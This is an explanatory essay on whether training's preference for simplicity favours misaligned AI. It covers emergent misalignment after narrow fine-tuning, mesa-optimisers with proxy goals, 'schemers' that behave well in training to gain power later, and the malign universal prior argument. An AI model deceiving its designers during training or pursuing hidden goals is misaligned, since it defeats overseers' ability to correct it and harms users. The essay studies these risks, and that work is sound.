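Experiments on language models test whether training favors changes that tolerate noise. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues harmful ends or otherwise acts against its designers' intentions. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) can make it broadly misaligned even if the data cover only one subject, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

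In a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why this happens. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers in general or only about medicine, and both would fit the data. Ordinary training produced the general behavior. To get the narrow behavior, they had to add a constraint that discouraged the model from changing its answers on other subjects.

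The narrow version had a higher loss on the medical data, even though it was made for that data. It also needed a weight change with a larger norm (overall size), and noise in the weights damaged it more. When Soligo and colleagues lifted the constraint and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability.

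All three measurements imply a shorter description for the general version under a natural code for the weights. Suppose the code treats small changes as more likely than large ones, following a bell curve. The bits needed for the size of the change then grow with the square of its norm, so doubling the norm quadruples them. If the change tolerates less noise, we need more bits to state it precisely enough, and if the loss is higher, the data take more bits too.

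However, neither norm nor noise tolerance measures Kolmogorov complexity. Adding 100 to each of a billion weights has a norm of about three million, but one line of code describes the change. Raising or lowering each weight by 0.0001 according to a coin flip has a norm of about three, but takes a billion bits to describe. A network with a billion random weights that it never uses is complex, yet it can absorb any amount of noise in those weights, while a shortest program can absorb almost none.

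The difference in K between the two versions may be tiny. Given the original model and the generally misaligned one, a short program can produce the narrow behaviour by using the original model to check whether a question is about medicine, then sending medical questions to the misaligned model and all others to the original. The experiment therefore shows which change training reaches and keeps more easily, but not that this change has the shorter program. This distinction matters for arguments that training favours simple goals.

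### How general is the general solution?

Zhang and colleagues looked for an easier way to avoid broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice while varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. None of the 29 schedules led to clearly better behaviour on other subjects at an equal or lower training loss. The small advantages that appeared shrank as they asked the models more questions.

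This fits the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but the test covered only one model and one dataset. The schedules also changed only the path of training, whereas Soligo and colleagues changed what training rewarded. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum.

Another of their experiments suggests that a preference for a simple harmful rule doesn't fully explain the misalignment. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from models losing their earlier safety training, which can happen when they learn almost anything new.

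Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that general misalignment is stronger on some prompts than on others. They gave fine-tuned models 822 prompts and had another AI model rate how evil each answer was. They also measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so more distant prompts drew less evil answers. The original models showed almost no such pattern. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it is less informative about any single prompt.

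The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The reformatted data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

They also looked inside the models for a shared "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity that researchers can remove to make a model behave better. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. "Give harmful answers on every subject" is therefore too short a description of what these models learned. An accurate description would also have to include how the harm depends on the subject and format of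 the question.

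## What kinds of agent does a preference for simplicity select?

Small neural networks are biased toward functions that compress well. It is much less clear whether this bias favours agents that plan, agents that imitate people or agents that deceive their designers. Arguments about agents are based on the bit counts of different things, such as a program, a goal or a whole simulated universe. Many of the claimed differences in bit count are small enough that choosing another code could reverse them.

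### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in enormously many ways, most of which are useless on new data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) asked why training tends to find the useful ones. They studied Boolean functions, which take several bits and return one. Seven input bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

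Since K is uncomputable, they measured each string with a version of the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads the string from one end and cuts it into words, starting a new word only when it can no longer copy from what it has already read. It cuts 010101… into three words: 0, 1 and the rest. A string's score is its number of words, averaged over both reading directions, times the logarithm of its length. That logarithm is 7 here, so the alternating string scores 21.

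This is a description length under one code, and it can miss simple patterns. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used the same measure and notes that the string depends on the order in which we list the inputs. The alternating string belongs to the function that returns its last input bit. If we shuffled the inputs, the same function would give a string that looks random. The 2018 paper therefore also counted the operations in a short logical formula for each function. According to Mingard and colleagues, such alternative measures give similar results.

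Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's probability roughly halved with each additional unit of measured complexity. Random weights thus played much the same role as random programs do in the universal prior.

To test whether this bias explains successful learning, they weakened it in one type of network by drawing the initial weights from a bell curve eight times as wide. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

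The weakly biased network's random weights still produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose that ten extra bits make each function 128 times less likely. There are 1,024 times as many functions at the higher level, so as a group they are eight times as likely. At the same rate, the functions at 120 bits are about a billion times as likely, as a group, as those at 20 bits. With a prior of 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity.

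In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, the learner that picks at random made steadily more errors. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed, because it rarely learned the complex functions even though it could represent them.

Most of this preference seems to come from the way weights map to functions, not from the training algorithm. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues multiplied chances like this by the probabilities under random weights, and predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be.

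The evidence for larger problems is weaker. The paper's earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), tested networks trained on up to 5,000 images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. Networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity again did worse, but these experiments required a different measure of complexity, and repeating the full calculation wasn't possible. The paper also suggests that much recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

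### One compressor's bias

Mingard and colleagues see a similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction, though they leave open whether it is superficial. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison helps. The networks' bias resembles that of a popular compressor and, like the bias of any computable method, suits some data and not others. We also learn little by calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, because any computable predictor counts as one for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Sterkenburg would rather ask which kinds of data this bias suits.

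Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful about the comparison. They argue that leading models, with their attention mechanisms and step-by-step reasoning, are moving towards being able to run any computation, which makes a prior over all programs a more natural idealisation. That may be right, but the Boolean experiments can't confirm it, because the networks they use perform a fixed number of operations and can't run arbitrary programs.

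The experiments also measure only a network's outputs. A planner and a lookup table that give the same answers get the same score, so we can't tell from the results which one a network contains.

### Programs that search

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that a preference for short programs could favour planners. A search procedure can be far shorter than a list of the actions it finds. Training might therefore produce a mesa-optimiser, their term for a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.

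Complexity here means the length of the algorithm inside the network, not the Kolmogorov complexity of its policy. As with the robot in the large maze, the saving can be millions of bits, which is too large for any ordinary change of encoding to reverse.

The main obstacle is time, because a network performs a limited number of steps for each output and may not be able to run the long search that allows the program to be so short. Models that write out their reasoning have more steps in which to search. Hubinger and colleagues recognised that a preference for fast programs disfavours mesa-optimisers.

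The argument also doesn't determine the planner's goal. If every exit in the training mazes has a green sign above it, "reach the exit" and "reach the green sign" produce the same moves. Under a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the program in bits, if the program for reaching the sign were 5 bits shorter, that goal would be 32 times as likely, even though the designer wanted the robot to reach the exit.

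### Do simple goals favour schemers?

A wrong goal is more dangerous if the agent understands that it is in training. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training might produce schemers, which behave well during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an agent this motive, so a search for short descriptions could select the simplest of these goals. An agent that wants what its designers want must have that particular goal, however many bits it takes to describe.

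The relevant quantity is the number of bits a model needs to represent its goal, given the concepts it has already learned. Carlsmith considered that this number might differ very little between goals. Suppose a model has a quadrillion concepts, or about 2⁵⁰, and its goal is one of them. It can specify any of them with 50 bits, so even a goal that took no bits would save only 50. That is about the size of three 16-bit weights, in a network that may have billions of weights.

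Under a strict prior of 2^(−K), a 50-bit difference would change the odds by a factor of a quadrillion. However, the interpreters for even very small languages are hundreds of bits long, so a different universal machine could reverse the comparison. We also don't know whether training responds to such small differences between goals. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias over complete functions, and adding a single word to a string could change its score by 7 bits. The misalignment experiments didn't measure K, so they don't settle this either.

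A schemer has to recognise when it is in training and work out that behaving well will serve its goal, which takes extra computation and perhaps extra code. An agent that simply wants to behave well can skip this reasoning.

### The length of an imitator

An agent could also have no goal of its own and just copy what a person would do. A language model probably has something like a function for predicting people's responses, because predicting text requires one. An imitator could be a short instruction to call that function with a description of the person and the situation. A schemer would have to call a planner and supply it with a goal, a model of the training process and a way to compare outcomes.

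We can compare their lengths by treating each design as a short program made of names for functions and concepts the model already has. Items the model uses more often get shorter names. Suppose each name takes 15 bits. If the imitator needs four names and the schemer needs six, the imitator takes 60 bits and the schemer takes 90. A prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits, would then favour the imitator by about a billion to one.

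But a few errors could cancel this advantage. Suppose the training data consist of a million answers, and the imitator's model of people gets some of them wrong. To fit the data perfectly, the program has to list these answers as exceptions, and the position of each one takes about 20 bits. Two exceptions therefore take about 40 bits, more than the imitator's 30-bit advantage. A schemer that works out exactly which answers get rewarded in training may not need such a list. A program that just predicts the answers in the training data may not need one either, although it could behave badly on questions unlike those in training.

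The length of a name also depends on the model's training data. If many texts in it discussed the schemer's design, the model might have a single concept for the whole design. Pointing to one of a trillion concepts takes about 40 bits, fewer than the imitator's 60.

These comparisons assume that a network stores its algorithms as compact programs with reusable parts, and that length alone determines how strongly training favors each one. Today's networks probably don't work this way. The figures therefore show that the answer is sensitive to small changes, and give little reason to expect either design.

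### Can we count the schemers?

Another argument for expecting schemers is that if far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, training may be more likely to find a goal that leads to scheming. The number of goals does matter under a universal prior, where a million programs of equal length together have about as much weight as one program that is 20 bits shorter.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same kind of count would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In the Boolean experiments, for instance, nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data are about as accurate as guessing on the remaining inputs, yet training finds ones that generalise well when the target is simple.

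This is a strong objection to counting every function once. Defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count programs or weight settings instead, since a simple function has more of them. But then the number of scheming goals doesn't by itself show that scheming is likely. If each of a million scheming goals takes 30 bits more to specify than the intended goal, together they have only about a thousandth of the intended goal's weight, though nobody knows the real figures. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a distinct goal, in which case there would be no separate goals to count or measure.

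### Could the universal prior contain manipulators?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior itself might be "malign". Some of its programs may contain beings who predict our data correctly for a while in order to mislead us later. The argument has five steps:

1. The prior includes short programs that simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes. The program doesn't have to describe it, because it follows from the laws and the starting conditions.
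3. Some of the inhabitants realise that people in other universes may use a universal prior to make important decisions, and want to influence them.
4. They guess which part of their universe the program uses as its output, and arrange for that part to match the data that a decision-maker is seeing.
5. Once their predictions have gained enough weight, they make a false one at a moment when it will change an important decision.

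In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu supports the first two steps with Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose few rules produce rich patterns. The later steps are more speculative, and whether they matter depends on how many bits they take.

Suppose we use the prior to predict what a camera will record. A direct program has to specify the laws of our universe, its starting conditions and the location of the camera. Specifying the location may take many bits, because the program has to pick out one device on one planet from everything else in the universe, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants' program has to specify their universe and the place where they write their output. It may need fewer bits than the direct program to pick out the camera, because the inhabitants care only about data that influence decisions, which rules out almost every other location.

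Cole Wyeth initially rejected the argument, but found this difference persuasive. He explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) that Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting. It therefore gives a low probability to its data coming from a predictor's sensors, a fact the inhabitants can explain in few bits. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, lists ten posts about it in *Malign Prior Arguments*, of which Wyeth's is the most recent.

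Nobody knows the real lengths of these programs. The figures in the next table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| What the program has to specify | Direct program | Inhabitants' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| The camera, among everything in the universe | 150 bits | – |
| The place where the inhabitants write | – | 50 bits |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that they decide to try | – | 10 bits |
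| Our data, among all the data they could imitate | – | 40 bits |
| Total | 250 bits | 200 bits |

With these figures, the inhabitants' program starts with 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the direct one. If specifying the place where they write took 120 bits instead of 50, the direct program would start with about a million times the weight of theirs.

### Replies to the malign prior argument

Much of the dispute is about which part of the universe the program reads. The inhabitants have no evidence about this, because they can't see the program's output and nothing in their universe depends on it. Critics conclude that the inhabitants can only guess, and that few would give up anything valuable for such a small chance. Defenders reply that the attempt could take few resources, and that the inhabitants could write in many places at once. They add that any rule for finding an ordinary camera is complicated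 too, so a simpler rule might well find something that a civilisation had deliberately made conspicuous.

Critics also propose a third program, which directly describes the data that matter to users of the universal prior. It would save the same bits as the inhabitants' program without containing anyone who wants to mislead us. It would receive more weight than the inhabitants' program if describing the prior takes fewer bits than describing a simple universe in which life evolves.

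In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist questions the third step. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They might still estimate its predictions, but having only an estimate makes precise manipulation harder.

Wyeth also argues that life in the other universe would have to evolve fairly early, because a program needs extra bits to specify a very late time. The inhabitants would need enormous computing power and would have to care about other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations that are trying the same thing.

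In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggests that one civilisation could run a trillion simulations of our world, each with about as much weight as the real one. But by the Kraft inequality, the weights of all the ways to read data from a universe add up to at most 1. If the simulations are equally easy to find, specifying a particular one takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion of them. Extra copies increase the simulations' total weight only if they make it more likely that a short rule for reading data will pick out a simulation of us.

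Experience should also count against the manipulators. If the direct program is 250 bits long, the prior's regret relative to it is at most 250 bits. Giving a probability of 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen adds about 10 bits of loss, so the prior could make that mistake at most 25 times. But a single mistake at the wrong moment could cause a disaster. Wyeth expects the prior to eventually predict as if nobody is interfering, though the possibility of interference could affect its predictions for many years. Wei Dai replies that simulators could keep restarting their simulations from our real history, so that their combined weight doesn't fall.

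A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could avoid manipulation by never doing what the simulators want, since they would then have no reason to simulate it. Another replies that the agent wouldn't recognise the manipulation. It would only see its model of the world predicting terrible results from most of the available actions, and it has to rely on that model to choose.

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. If so, replacing the universal prior might not solve it, because other ways of reasoning could also lead an agent to take such simulators seriously.

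However, Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring program length relative to available information, which could weaken the argument. If a computer has files that describe our physics and identify its camera, a direct program can refer to them in a few bits. The inhabitants' program can use the same files, but it still has to specify another universe and where to read the output.

Any real predictor would also have to limit running time. Another participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post notes that such a limit would usually exclude simulations of our own universe, because they take too much computation. It should exclude simulations of most other universes with intelligent life for the same reason. The predictor would have to rely on faster programs, some of which might be learned predictors with goals of their own. This brings back the problem Hubinger and colleagues described. Wyeth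 thinks the malign prior argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.
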